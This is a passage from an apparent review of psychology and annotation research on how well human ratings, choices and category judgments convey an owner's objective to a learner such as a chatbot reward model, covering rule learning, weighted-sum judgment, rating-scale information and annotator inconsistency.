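| III and V | Black, with one exception swapped in | Harder |
| IV | At least two of black, round and large | Harder |
| VI | An odd number of black, round and large | Hardest |

A sharp rule on one feature is thus the easiest to learn. Type II is an interaction, because whether black counts for or against an object depends on its shape. Type IV is a weighted sum with a cut-off, in which an object gets one point for each of the three features and is accepted if it has at least two points. People find Type IV harder than Type II, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they conveyed weighted sums well and interactions badly.

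Other work on categories supports this. Levering, Conaway and Kurtz (2019) report that rules like Type II are highly learnable and that people sometimes pick them up quickly. Snoddy and Kurtz added a fourth, irrelevant feature. People still learned the one-feature rule rapidly, but most made hardly any progress on Type IV despite long training. Chatbot answers have many irrelevant features, so annotators may struggle to learn a balance of several aims from examples alone. Two-valued features may make Type II unusually easy, however, because they let its rule fit in a short phrase. Interactions between continuous features could be much harder to learn.

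In *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning*, Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2006) ran six chains, one starting from each of the six types. Participants saw two drawings of amoebae from one species and chose which of 15 possible categories matched the species. The computer then picked two new examples from the chosen category and asked the same person again, for ten rounds. One-feature rules came to dominate all six chains.

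From all the participants' choices, Griffiths and colleagues estimated a total prior probability of 0.687 for the six one-feature (Type I) rules, 0.136 for the six Type II rules and 0.012 for the eight Type IV rules. Any particular one-feature rule was therefore about 76 times as likely as a particular Type IV rule, and a particular Type II rule about 15 times as likely. When participants saw three examples instead of two, the chains moved towards one-feature rules more slowly and were still moving after ten rounds, as the Bayesian account predicts.

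Type VI did better than in 1961, with a higher prior per category than Types III, IV and V. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that this is because participants could see the examples and all the possible categories at once and had nothing to memorise. If so, some of the difficulty in the older experiments came from memory, and an annotator with the instructions in front of her would avoid that difficulty. The researchers excluded 48 of the 117 participants from the analysis because they were more likely than not to have been clicking at random.

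These features have no scale, so they cannot show what happens to a limit such as "no riskier than this". Ferdinand and Perfors (2020), in *The evolution of category systems within and between learners*, came closer by having people learn two made-up names for ten shades on a single scale. The scale ran from dark to light grey in one experiment and from purple to blue in another. The first person in each chain learned names the researchers had assigned at random, with five shades per name. Each later person learned from the previous person's answers, and the chain ended when two people in a row gave identical answers.

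Of the 90 chains in the two experiments, 82 settled within eight people. Seventy of these ended with one sharp cut-off, with one name for all the shades on one side and the other name for the rest. Only six ended with two cut-offs, which a rule like "neither too dark nor too light" requires, even though two cut-offs can be arranged in four times as many ways. Of the 1,024 ways to name ten shades, 72 have two cut-offs and 18 have one.

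Ferdinand and Perfors also had people learn repeatedly from their own answers. Of the 153 such chains that settled, 38 (25%) ended with two cut-offs, compared with 7% when different people passed the names along. Individuals can therefore keep a band in the middle, but it tends to disappear when it is passed between people. The comparison is imperfect because people who learn from their own answers get more practice and may remember earlier rounds.

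A sharp cut-off is therefore not an obstacle by itself. The only evidence to the contrary comes from an experiment with bars that Lucas and colleagues include. An S-shaped curve, a threshold with softened edges, produced an average error of 0.39, the worst of the five relations tested, compared with 0.15 for a straight line. Those participants had to reproduce the height of the curve at every point, while a person naming shades only has to know which side of the cut-off a shade is on. Asking annotators whether an answer is acceptable may therefore convey a limit better than asking for a finely graded score.

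An owner who cares about dangerous doses needs the limit to be in the right place, but people could agree that there is a limit and still misplace it. The chains of shades show that people readily settle on a sharp limit. However, the chains began with random names, so there was no correct cut-off for anyone to preserve.

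## Weighing several considerations: interaction graphs and bail decisions

People learn a rule like "black and round, or white and square" fairly easily, although it combines two features. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the psychologists Graeme Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain tested how many variables a person can combine in this way. They gave 30 academics sets of bar graphs showing interactions between made-up variables, and asked them to complete a description of each set to match the graphs.

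The problems involved between two and five variables. In the medical assistant example, the interaction between risk and certainty is two-way. In a three-way interaction, the extra harm from sounding certain would be larger for patients than for pharmacists. In a four-way interaction, that gap between patients and pharmacists would depend on a fourth variable, such as whether the drug needs a prescription.

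Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions the academics did no better than chance. Halford and colleagues concluded that four related variables are about the most that people can handle. According to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a summary for the press, participants became less confident as the problems grew, and their comments included "I kept losing information".

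### Why an interaction cannot be split up

A person can work out a weighted sum one feature at a time. She starts with the points for helpfulness, subtracts some for risk, then some for length, and only has to remember the running total. Ten features take longer to add up than three, but she has no more to remember at once. The limit that Halford and colleagues found therefore doesn't restrict how many features an objective can have.

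This is not possible when features interact. In the hardest of the six category types, an object belongs if it has an odd number of the features black, round and large. Half of the black objects belong, as do half of the round ones and half of the large ones, so no single feature is informative. Pairs of features do not help either. Of the two objects that are black and round, for example, only the large one belongs. Anyone who judges the features separately and adds up the results will do no better than guessing.

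*Planning Following Stroke* (Andrews, Halford and colleagues, 2014) describes two ways around the limit. One is to divide a task into steps and do them in order, which works only if no single step involves too many variables. The other is to chunk several variables into one. Speed, for example, is distance divided by time, but a driver reads it from a dial as a single number. The drawback is that she can't tell from the dial alone how her speed would change if the same trip took longer.

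The owner of the medical assistant could similarly combine risk and certainty into one impression of how dangerously misleading an answer is, and then weigh that against helpfulness. This would work well enough for rating the answer. But to correct a bad answer, she has to consider risk and certainty separately again to see whether the assistant should recommend a safer drug or just express less certainty.

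The experiment used made-up variables so that participants would have no ready-made chunks. A pharmacist has plenty, so she may handle more variables than the academics could, at least in her own field. She may also not need to combine the variables at all. Juslin, Karlsson and Olsson (2008), in *Information integration in multiple cue judgment*, propose that people add up considerations one by one when they judge deliberately, and rely on memories of earlier examples when the combined effect is not the sum of the separate effects. On this account, a pharmacist could recognise a dangerous combination because it resembles one she has seen before, but an annotator new to the subject has no such memories.

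The results also give little reason to worry about simple interactions like the one between risk and certainty, because the sharp decline came only at four variables. And the academics were reading a relation from a page, which is a different task from expressing their own wishes.

What people do when they reach the limit may matter more for feedback than exactly where the limit is. In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford warned that an overloaded worker may fall back on a simpler version of the task that leaves something out. An annotator who did this would still give a rating that looked confident. If she did it consistently, her ratings would be identical to those of someone who had the simpler objective, so no learner could tell the two apart from the ratings alone.

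### Estimating weights from judgments

Psychologists have a standard way of working out what someone's judgments depend on, called policy capturing. A researcher shows one person many cases, each described by the same cues (pieces of information that she may use in reaching a judgment), and asks her to judge every case. Linear regression then estimates her weights:

Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₖXₖ + ε

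Y is her judgment of a case, X₁ to Xₖ are the values of the k cues, and each β is the weight she seems to give to that cue. ε is the part of her judgment that the weighted sum doesn't explain. Regression picks the weights that minimize the sum of the squared ε values across cases. The robot arms learned the same kind of weighted sum, but from pushes instead of ratings.

*"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) describes a 1976 study in which 16 managers of insurance agencies evaluated job candidates using 66 cues. The researchers fitted weights to each manager's judgments and checked them on cases they had held back. The correlation between the weighted sum and the manager's judgments ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. For the managers' average judgments it was 0.74, presumably because their separate lapses partly cancelled out.

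*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined 78 papers of this kind, covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. The average correlation between people's judgments and the best-fitting weighted sum was 0.80. A correlation that high means the weighted sum accounts for 64% of the variation in the judgments.

That is a good fit for a formula that leaves out thresholds, priorities and interactions, but it doesn't show that people judge by weighted sums. The unexplained 36% may arise because the person is erratic, because she uses information that the researcher did not record, or because she consistently follows a rule that is not a weighted sum. The correlation is the same in each case. Showing her some of the cases twice would help, because a person who is following a rule will give the same answer both times.

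Every task in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection had a correct answer, such as whether it would rain. They also report the correlation between what a weighted sum misses in the person's judgments and what a weighted sum misses in the correct answers. This correlation averages only 0.05, but that does not rule out judgments that aren't weighted sums. If someone applies a sharp rule to a task whose correct answers really are a weighted sum, the correlation will be close to zero however sharp her rule is. Many of the experimental papers did not report the correlation, and Karelaia and Hogarth then assumed that it was zero.

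### Judging the parts better than the whole

The same literature offers some of the best evidence that people judge one feature at a time more easily than several together. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors recorded individual features of each biopsy, then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had virtually no correlation with how long the patients survived, but a regression that combined the features they had recorded did predict survival.

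The doctors had therefore seen the relevant information but lost it when they combined it into an overall rating. The regression had an advantage because its weights came from the patients' actual survival times. Still, one would expect an expert's overall rating to predict survival better than chance.

Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing and measuring the right variables but bad at integrating them. Karelaia and Hogarth's results are consistent with this. With two or three cues, people's weights matched the correct weights at 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. With more cues, the match was only 0.71. The number of cues did not affect how consistently people applied their weights. Experts applied their weights more consistently than novices, but were no better at finding the correct weights once Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for differences between the tasks.

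The doctors were bad at predicting survival because they did not know how much each feature mattered. As with curves, this is a bigger problem for an annotator, who has to infer someone else's weights, than for an owner, who decides for herself how much risk matters.

Inconsistency affects them both. Doherty and colleagues give an approximate formula for how closely two people's judgments will agree:

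agreement ≈ similarity of their weights × consistency of the first × consistency of the second

If an owner and an annotator have the same weights, but each applies them with a consistency of 0.80, their judgments will correlate at only 0.64. The owner could easily conclude that the annotator has different priorities and try to fix a disagreement that does not exist.

A fitted weighted sum removes this kind of noise, so it often predicts better than the person it came from. In one study that Dawes describes, psychology students at the University of Illinois used ten measures to predict other students' grades. Researchers fitted a weighted sum to each psychology student's predictions, without using the real grades, and in every case the sum predicted the grades better than the student did. A learner that fits a weighted sum to someone's feedback can therefore represent her policy better than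 any single piece of feedback does. But regression removes everything that does not fit a weighted sum, so it discards deliberate exceptions along with slips.

The scale of the features can also determine whether people or weighted sums seem to judge better. In 1976 Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict from five financial ratios which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. He found that 77% of the officers did better than weighted sums fitted to their own predictions. Lewis Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, so he rescaled them and fitted the sums again to the same predictions. This time, 72% of the weighted sums did better than the officers. When people do worse than a weighted sum, it is worth checking whether the features are on a suitable scale before blaming people's judgment.

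### A rule that stops at the first decisive cue

A weighted sum describes compensatory judgment, in which a strong point on one cue can make up for a weak point on another. Non-compensatory judgment does not allow this. For example, a person might look at the most important cue first and move on to the next only if the first does not settle the matter.

A weighted sum can rank cases just as a strict priority would. It does so when the cues are all yes-or-no questions and the weights are what Karelaia and Hogarth call non-compensatory, meaning that each weight is larger than all the smaller ones put together. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, for example, a yes on the first question adds 4 points, which outweighs the 3 points from a yes on both of the others.

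People did worse on tasks whose correct answers followed weights like these. Their judgments correlated with the correct answers at 0.51, compared with 0.57 for compensatory weights and 0.66 when all the cues counted equally. But many participants had to learn the weights during the task, and Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that people start by expecting something simpler, so this result is weaker support than it appears for the idea that priorities are hard to convey. The weighted sum also fitted people's judgments less well on these tasks (0.74, against 0.82 on the others). Karelaia and Hogarth interpret this as inconsistency, but it could also mean that more people had switched to a rule.

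In 2003 the psychologist Mandeep Dhami tested such a rule on several hundred bail hearings in two London courts. The law expects magistrates to weigh many considerations, including the seriousness of the charge, the defendant's record and ties to the community. Dhami compared a weighted sum with a rule that stops at the first decisive cue. In one court, the first cue was whether the prosecution had opposed bail or asked for conditions. If it had, the rule predicted conditions or custody. If not, the next cue was whether an earlier court had imposed conditions or custody, and the last was whether the police had. If none of these cues was present, the rule predicted unconditional bail. In both courts, the simple rule predicted the magistrates' decisions better than the weighted sum.

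This does not prove that the magistrates ignored everything else. The prosecution presumably looks at the charge and the record before deciding what to ask for, so magistrates who weighed those facts carefully would often reach the same answer. Psychologists have long made this point about weighted sums, and it applies to rules too. Dawes uses Paul Hoffman's word "paramorphic" for a formula that imitates a person's judgments without describing how she reaches them.

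A good fit also does not show that a weighted sum is right. Suppose a court refuses bail whenever the prosecution objects, and otherwise refuses it only to defendants with weak community ties. The table shows 100 invented cases. The last column gives the scores from a regression in which refusal is coded as 1, release as 0, and community ties as 0 for weak, 1 for some and 2 for strong.

| Prosecution objects | Ties | Number of cases | Court's decision | Score from weighted sum |
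|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Weak | 25 | Refuse | 0.8 |
| No | Some | 10 | Release | 0.4 |
| No | Strong | 40 | Release | 0.0 |
| Yes | Weak | 15 | Refuse | 1.2 |
| Yes | Some | 8 | Refuse | 0.8 |
| Yes | Strong | 2 | Refuse | 0.4 |

The fitted formula is roughly:

score = 0.83 + 0.37 × objection − 0.42 × ties

If a score above 0.5 predicts refusal, the formula gets 98 of the 100 decisions right. Its scores correlate with the decisions at 0.91, well above the average in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection. Yet it gets the court's priorities backwards. The court never looks at ties once the prosecution has objected, but in the formula, going from weak to strong ties changes the score by more than twice as much as an objection does. A reader of the formula would therefore think the court cares mainly about ties.

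The formula is wrong only about the two defendants with strong ties whose release the prosecution opposed. Such cases are too rare to affect the weights much. A system that applied the formula elsewhere would release every defendant with strong ties, whatever the prosecution said. In a district where the prosecution opposed release for 30 of every 100 defendants despite their strong ties, the system would get at least 30 of every 100 decisions wrong.

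The court in this example applied its rule without error and expressed every decision clearly. A learner that could represent the rule, such as one with an extra term for ties when the prosecution objects, would have recovered it exactly from the same 100 decisions. People may therefore follow sharp rules that the usual analysis of their judgments fails to capture.

Recent experiments suggest that simple rules are common. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed in nine ways. A full weighted sum explained choices better than any of several simpler rules for only 40% of participants.

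About half of the participants choosing between homes relied on a single attribute, compared with only about 15% of those choosing between films. Participants may have simplified less with films because the choice had consequences. They had to watch the trailer of one of the films they had chosen, whereas the homes were hypothetical. But homes and films also differ in other ways.

If a person cares about nine things but her choices reflect only one, no learner could recover the other eight from those choices. That would be the kind of loss in judgment the hypothesis predicts. But Morris and colleagues had no independent record of what participants wanted, and someone who always chose the larger home may have cared only about size.

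### What people know about their own weights

Psychologists were long pessimistic about learning people's weights by asking them. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, notes that the weights people report typically correlate at between 0.40 and 0.70 with weights estimated by other methods, such as from their choices. Doherty and colleagues mention a study in which 40 university faculty members assigned salaries to colleagues described on paper and stated how much each factor should count. For all 40, weights fitted to their salary decisions predicted their decisions on new cases better than their stated weights did.

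Mistakes about other people's weights may do more harm. After a three-month strike at the Dow Chemical Company in 1971, negotiators from both sides took part in a re-enactment and rated 25 possible contracts. The weights they reported did not closely match their ratings. They were also wrong about what their counterparts wanted, although they had negotiated with them for years and were confident that they knew.

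However, a mismatch between stated and fitted weights isn't necessarily the person's mistake. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that such a test compares two reconstructions, one from the person's judgments and one from her description, and either could be faulty. The court in the table could truthfully say that an objection always comes first, and a researcher who trusted the regression would still conclude that the court did not understand its own decisions.

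Morris and colleagues similarly criticize earlier research for assuming that everybody used a full weighted sum. When they instead fitted the method each participant actually used, the average correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. These averages are high partly because participants who used only one attribute just had to name it. Without those participants, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

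Participants seem to have known something about their decisions that their choices did not reveal. Morris and colleagues showed the same choices to other people and paid them to guess the weights accurately, and these observers did clearly worse than the participants.

People can also recognise a policy they might find hard to put into words. In a 1989 study by Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty, described by Doherty and colleagues, 40 accounting students evaluated 160 hypothetical job offers, each with 19 attributes. The researchers estimated how much weight each student gave to each attribute. Eleven students later returned and looked through a table of all 40 policies, each shown as 19 numbers, and seven picked out their own. A random guess would be right about once in 40 attempts, so the probability of seven or more correct guesses among eleven people is about two in a billion.

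Doherty and colleagues compare this to faces, since most people can pick out a photograph of themselves but would struggle to describe their face accurately in words and numbers. The students who came back may have been unusually interested in the subject, although two later studies found similar results. Recognition also requires less knowledge than description. A student who cared far more than most about staying near home could find her row from that one number without knowing the other 18. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to find their own prescribing policies among those of other doctors. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than the ones a statistical analysis had produced.

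Asking people directly is therefore more promising than the older research suggested, at least for finding out which features matter and roughly how much. It also avoids the smoothing in the bail example, since people can state a priority outright in a written rule. But it is probably best to treat an owner's description of her goal, like the reasons annotators give for their choices, as a second source of evidence to compare with the ratings or choices themselves. If an owner's description and ratings disagree, a researcher can show her the policy that each implies and ask which one she recognises as her goal.

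People are less reliable at describing how they combine their weights into a choice. Morris and colleagues also asked participants which method they had used, such as considering every attribute or looking at only one. Between 35% and 47% described their method correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. So a person may know that she cares a lot about risk and a little about helpfulness, yet be unable to say whether a sufficiently helpful answer could ever make up for the risk. Showing her a very helpful answer that is slightly too risky and asking whether she would accept it is probably a better way to find out than asking which kind of rule she follows.

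## Rating on a scale

The owner of the medical assistant could also ask annotators to rate each answer's risk from 1 to 10. Ratings are quick to give and can convey more detail than a yes or no, but how much more depends first on how many levels of risk an annotator can tell apart.

### How many levels people can distinguish

In an absolute judgment, a person assigns a value to one thing without comparing it to others. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviews experiments on how well people do this. In one, listeners heard one tone at a time from a numbered set and gave its number. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but often made mistakes with five or more.

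Miller measured their performance in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, and each further bit doubles the number of options:

options = 2^bits

Distinguishing four options takes 2 bits of information, and distinguishing eight takes 3. The information that a person transmits is the amount by which her answer reduces the uncertainty about the tone.

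The same measure applies to ratings. Suppose answers come in eight equally common levels of risk, so there are 3 bits to convey. Suppose also that an annotator can always tell which pair of neighbouring levels an answer belongs to (1 or 2, 3 or 4, and so on), but has to guess within the pair. One bit of uncertainty remains, so her eight-point rating conveys 2 bits, the same as a perfect rating on a four-point scale.

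As the experimenters added tones, the transmitted information rose to about 2.5 bits and then levelled off. Miller called this ceiling the channel capacity. Since 2^2.5 is about 5.7, listeners did no better than someone who could tell six pitches apart perfectly and no more. Capacities for other features were similar:

| What people judged | Capacity in bits | Equivalent levels |
|---|---|---|
| Saltiness | 1.9 | 4 |
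| Loudness | 2.3 | 5 |
| Pitch | 2.5 | 6 |
| Pitch and loudness together | 3.1 | 9 |
| Position on a line | 3.25 | 10 |
| Position in a square | 4.6 | 24 |

Across the single features Miller reviewed, people could distinguish a little over six levels on average (2.6 bits), with a range from three to about fifteen. People with absolute pitch are an exception and can name 50 or 60 tones. A pharmacist may likewise distinguish more levels of risk than other people.

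Each level also covers more when the range is wider. Changing the range of pitches by a factor of about 20 hardly changed the number of bits. People who could tell apart five high tones, or five low ones, could not tell all ten apart when the experimenters mixed them. If an annotator spreads six levels of risk over everything from harmless to deadly, the owner's limit may well fall in the middle of a level. Showing the owner only answers near the limit might let her place it more precisely, although Miller's evidence comes from simple sensations, not written answers.

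The limit on absolute judgment is easy to confuse with the limit on short-term memory, because people can also hold about seven items in mind. Miller considered the resemblance a coincidence. Absolute judgment is limited by the number of bits, while memory is limited by the number of items. People can repeat back about nine binary digits, which carry 1 bit each, or about five words from a list of a thousand, which carry about 10 bits each. If memory had a fixed capacity in bits, someone who could hold only nine binary digits could not hold even one of those words.

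Written instructions can therefore reduce how much an annotator has to remember without helping her tell a risk of 6 from a risk of 7. Showing her a reference answer next to the one she is rating might help, since Miller lists relative judgment among the ways around the limit. However, a single comparison conveys little about the size of a difference.

### Judging several features at once

When people judge two features at once, the second adds less information than it provides when judged alone. If people had judged pitch and loudness together as well as they judge each separately, they would have transmitted 4.8 bits, enough to distinguish about 28 combinations. They transmitted 3.1 bits, enough to distinguish about nine.

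In the most ambitious experiment, the sounds varied in six ways, with five possible values for each, and listeners rated every feature separately. Their ratings transmitted 7.2 bits, equivalent to telling about 150 sounds apart. That is far more than for any single feature, but only 1.2 bits per feature, slightly better than telling high from low. Miller concluded that people can make "relatively crude judgments of several things simultaneously".

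This supports the idea that people judge one feature at a time more accurately than several together. It doesn't show that people are bad at trading features off, because the listeners never had to weigh loudness against pitch.

Much more information is lost if a person has to give one overall number. A five-point rating can carry at most 2.3 bits, because 2^2.3 is about 5. A listener who had 7.2 bits to report would lose at least 4.9 of them. The form of the feedback causes this loss, not her hearing, so separate ratings for separate qualities would avoid some of it.

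Overall ratings probably work best when features rise and fall together. In one experiment that Miller describes, people transmitted about 2.7 bits when size, brightness or colour varied alone, and 4.1 bits when all three changed in step. An annotator may thus easily recognise an answer that is better in every way, but she can't rely on features agreeing when an answer is more helpful and also riskier.

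### The same score for opposite reasons

Suppose an annotator rates answers about a painkiller from 1 to 5 by starting at 1, adding points for helpfulness and subtracting points for risk:

| | Helpfulness | Risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A: full instructions, but no warning about alcohol | 4 | 2 | 1 + 4 − 2 = 3 |
| Answer B: safe, but leaves out how often to take it | 2 | 0 | 1 + 2 − 0 = 3 |

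Answer A needs a warning and answer B needs more content, but they get the same rating. If the owner's limit on risk is 1, she cannot enforce it with a minimum rating either, because any minimum that lets B through also lets A through.

A learner that knows the helpfulness and risk of each answer can recover the annotator's weights from enough ratings, just as researchers estimate people's weights from their judgments. But a reward model usually gets only the text and the rating. Answers also differ in length, tone and much else, so the model has to infer from many ratings which of these differences affected them.

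Sometimes the feature behind a rating changes from one day to the next. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined cases in which someone had rated the same chatbot answer more than once on a 100-point scale. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. That is plausible, but carelessness could have produced the same two ratings.

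These cases are not typical, because they were selected for having ratings at least 15 points apart. Among all 683 pairs of identical or very similar exchanges rated by the same person, about 20% had ratings that far apart. Some of these differences had no obvious reason. For example, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

### Why more points may not help

A finer scale cannot convey distinctions that the person doesn't make. In one of Miller's examples, people judged the position of a pointer on a line. Some could answer with any number from 0 to 100, while others could choose only from the positions the experimenters were using. Both groups transmitted about 3.25 bits.

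Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate a shop or restaurant on scales of different lengths, and 129 of them repeated the questionnaire one to three weeks later. The correlation between their first and second ratings was 0.88 for the two-point scale, 0.94 for the eight- and nine-point scales, and 0.90 for the 101-point scale. The 101-point scale was significantly less reliable than the eight- and nine-point scales. But according to *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), findings on whether more points are better are inconclusive.

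Ratings also carry less information when people use only part of the scale. Shan, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Two is better than one*, report that the average eBay seller has 99.3% positive ratings. A yes-or-no rating can carry 1 bit if both answers are equally common, but at most 0.06 bits if 99.3% of answers are yes. Asking buyers whether a purchase was their best ever would spread the answers out more.

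Finer scales can also discourage people from answering. *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes* (Hu, Ahn and Jasin, 2026) estimates from film ratings that a five-point answer carries about 1.7 times as much information as a like or dislike. Information here means how precisely an answer lets us estimate an item's average value, rather than a number of bits. By this estimate, five points are better as long as they reduce the number of completed ratings by less than about 40%. When Netflix tested thumbs up or down against five stars, the thumbs drew about three times as many ratings, which more than makes up for the coarser answers.

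Their model also shows that a rating is most informative when the item is close to a boundary between two categories, where people disagree about which to choose. If everyone agrees that an answer is safe, another "safe" rating gives little information about how safe it is. An owner who wants to locate a limit on risk should therefore mostly rate borderline answers.

### Getting more from five points

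The benefit of a finer scale depends on how the ratings are combined. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) asked 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics at family gatherings. Everyone answered every question on an 11-point scale. The researchers then converted these answers to five-point and two-point scales, so all three sets of ratings came from the same judgments.

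The task was to predict the spread of answers in one group of 19 people from the answers of a few people in the other group. One method averaged the answers and adjusted the result towards the usual spread. The other used a small neural network trained on different questions. With two-point answers, the network needed about 17 people to match the predictions that averaging made from 18. With five-point answers it needed only about ten, or 44% fewer, and with 11-point answers it needed 54% fewer.

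Averaging predicts how many people will give a score of 2 or less using only whether each person's score was 2 or less. The network can also use how far above or below 2 each score was and who gave it. If someone usually gives harsh scores, a mild one from her suggests that other people will be even more positive. Answers on a two-point scale contain too little detail for the network's approach to help much.

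In a version closer to how reward models learn, the methods had to predict only what share of people would favor one side. The network's saving in ratings with five-point answers fell to 29%, not counting the extra ratings needed to train it. In Kagrecha and colleagues' example, averaging takes 20 ratings on each of 10,000 questions, or 200,000 in total. The network takes 14 on each, plus 20 more on 1,000 of the questions for training, or 160,000 in total, so the overall saving is 20%.

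Finer ratings help when the same people rate many items and the learner keeps the detail. Developers lose most of this benefit if, before training, they reduce graded preferences to which item won. The benefit could be smaller when each annotator sees only a fraction of the items, as is usually the case. People might also have answered differently if they had been given only two options.

### The same comparison three days later

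How strongly people say they prefer something also gives some indication of whether they will state the same preference again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) reported a study in which people compared two answers to questions they had previously asked a chatbot. They could rate one answer as much better or slightly better, or both as about the same. Ten participants returned after three days and judged some of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

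When the raters repeated 75 comparisons, they preferred the same answer as before in 51 (68%). They did so in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had first called that answer much better, and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it slightly better.

If every comparison were equally hard and nobody switched to "about the same", 68% agreement would mean that people choose their usual side 80% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. But with only 75 judgments, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way even if all of them were independent, and the difference between "much" and "slightly" could easily be chance. Some people may also have switched to "about the same", which is a smaller change than a reversal.

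The researchers tested their reward model only on strong preferences because the slight ones were inconsistent. This gives a cleaner test, but slight preferences matter for learning tradeoffs. When an owner barely prefers a safer answer to a more helpful one, her choice shows fairly precisely how much helpfulness she would give up for safety. A strong preference is compatible with a much wider range of weights on safety and helpfulness.

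People may be more consistent at other kinds of judgment. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and their ratings were highly stable when they saw the same pairs again in reverse order. Annotators agreed with each other more about similarity of form than about similarity of meaning or overall similarity. Rating similarity doesn't require deciding which answer is better, so these results don't contradict the repeat test.

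### What averaging can restore

If one person's ratings are coarse and unsteady, the obvious solution is to average many people's. Shan and colleagues prove that this can work even with yes-or-no ratings, if different raters use different cut-offs. Suppose four people judge whether an answer is good enough, each with a different cut-off: the top 80%, 60%, 40% or 20% of answers. The number of yeses places the answer in one of five equal groups, even though each person gives only one bit. If each question depends on the previous replies, four questions are enough for sixteen groups. The proof assumes that people can apply their cut-offs exactly, which is hard for annotators.

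Averaging ratings can reveal differences smaller than one point only if the raters differ. If everyone privately values one answer at 3.6 and another at 3.8, and they all round to the nearest whole number, both answers average exactly 4, no matter how many people rate them. Independent errors help because they push some ratings, but not others, across the rounding boundary.

Averaging cannot remove an error that all raters share. Suppose answer A deserves 3.6 and answer B deserves 3.8, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The table shows how often B gets the higher average, first with only random errors and then when all raters also give A an extra half point because it is longer. The table ignores rounding.

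| Raters per answer | Random errors only | Shared half-point bonus for A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 42% |
| 25 | 76% | 14% |
| 100 | 92% | 2% |

With a shared bias, adding raters makes the wrong result more certain.

Real raters seem to lean in the same direction. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the two best predictors of which answer people preferred were more headings and greater length, ahead of how relevant the personal information was. Perhaps people found such answers more useful, in which case this preference is part of the objective and not a bias. The labelling of the scale is a clearer case of bias. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* describes a study in which people chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to +5 than when it ran from 0 to 10, although the descriptions at each end were the same.

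Less consistent raters may also give systematically higher or lower ratings than others. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed ratings of how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher, out of 100, than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The scale's upper limit may explain part of the gap, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

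Averaging also makes it harder to convey an objective with a sharp limit. If ten annotators each reject answers whose risk is above their own limit, and those limits are spread evenly between 3 and 7, the share who accept an answer falls gradually as its risk rises. This happens because of the same differences between raters that make fine rankings possible. A learner that sees only the average cannot distinguish these annotators from ten people who have no limit and all think answers get steadily worse as risk rises.

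## Judging the answers of language models

An annotator comparing two chatbot answers has a harder job than someone naming the pitch of a tone. She has to read a few hundred words, remember what the user asked, check the facts, notice what is missing, and reduce it all to one number or choice. If any of these steps fails to reflect the owner's objective, the final number or choice doesn't show which step failed. Researchers have tried to find out by asking people to mark specific errors, tracking what they read, and collecting their reasons.

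### What overall scores miss

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) tested how much of an answer's quality a single score captures. The researchers collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, written by people or by four language models that are long out of date. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error, such as factual errors, repetition, misrepresenting the source and refusing a reasonable request. A separate group rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

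The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source lowered it much less. Four kinds of error, including harmful content, had no measurable effect, but these errors were the rarest.

This would worry an owner who puts accuracy first, but it doesn't yet show that the raters failed to convey a goal. Their task was to say how happy they would be to receive each answer, and nobody had told them to put accuracy first. They may have missed the errors, or noticed them and not minded much.

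Mistakes by the first group could also have produced the low weight. Suppose 20% of the texts contain a factual error, but the crowdworkers mark only 4% of texts, and half of those marks are wrong. Then 50% of the marked texts contain an error, but so do about 19% of the unmarked ones. Even if every error lowers a text's overall quality score by a full point, the marked texts will score only about 0.3 points lower on average than the unmarked ones. Crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind of error (0.64, against 0.94 for refusals, where 1 is perfect agreement).

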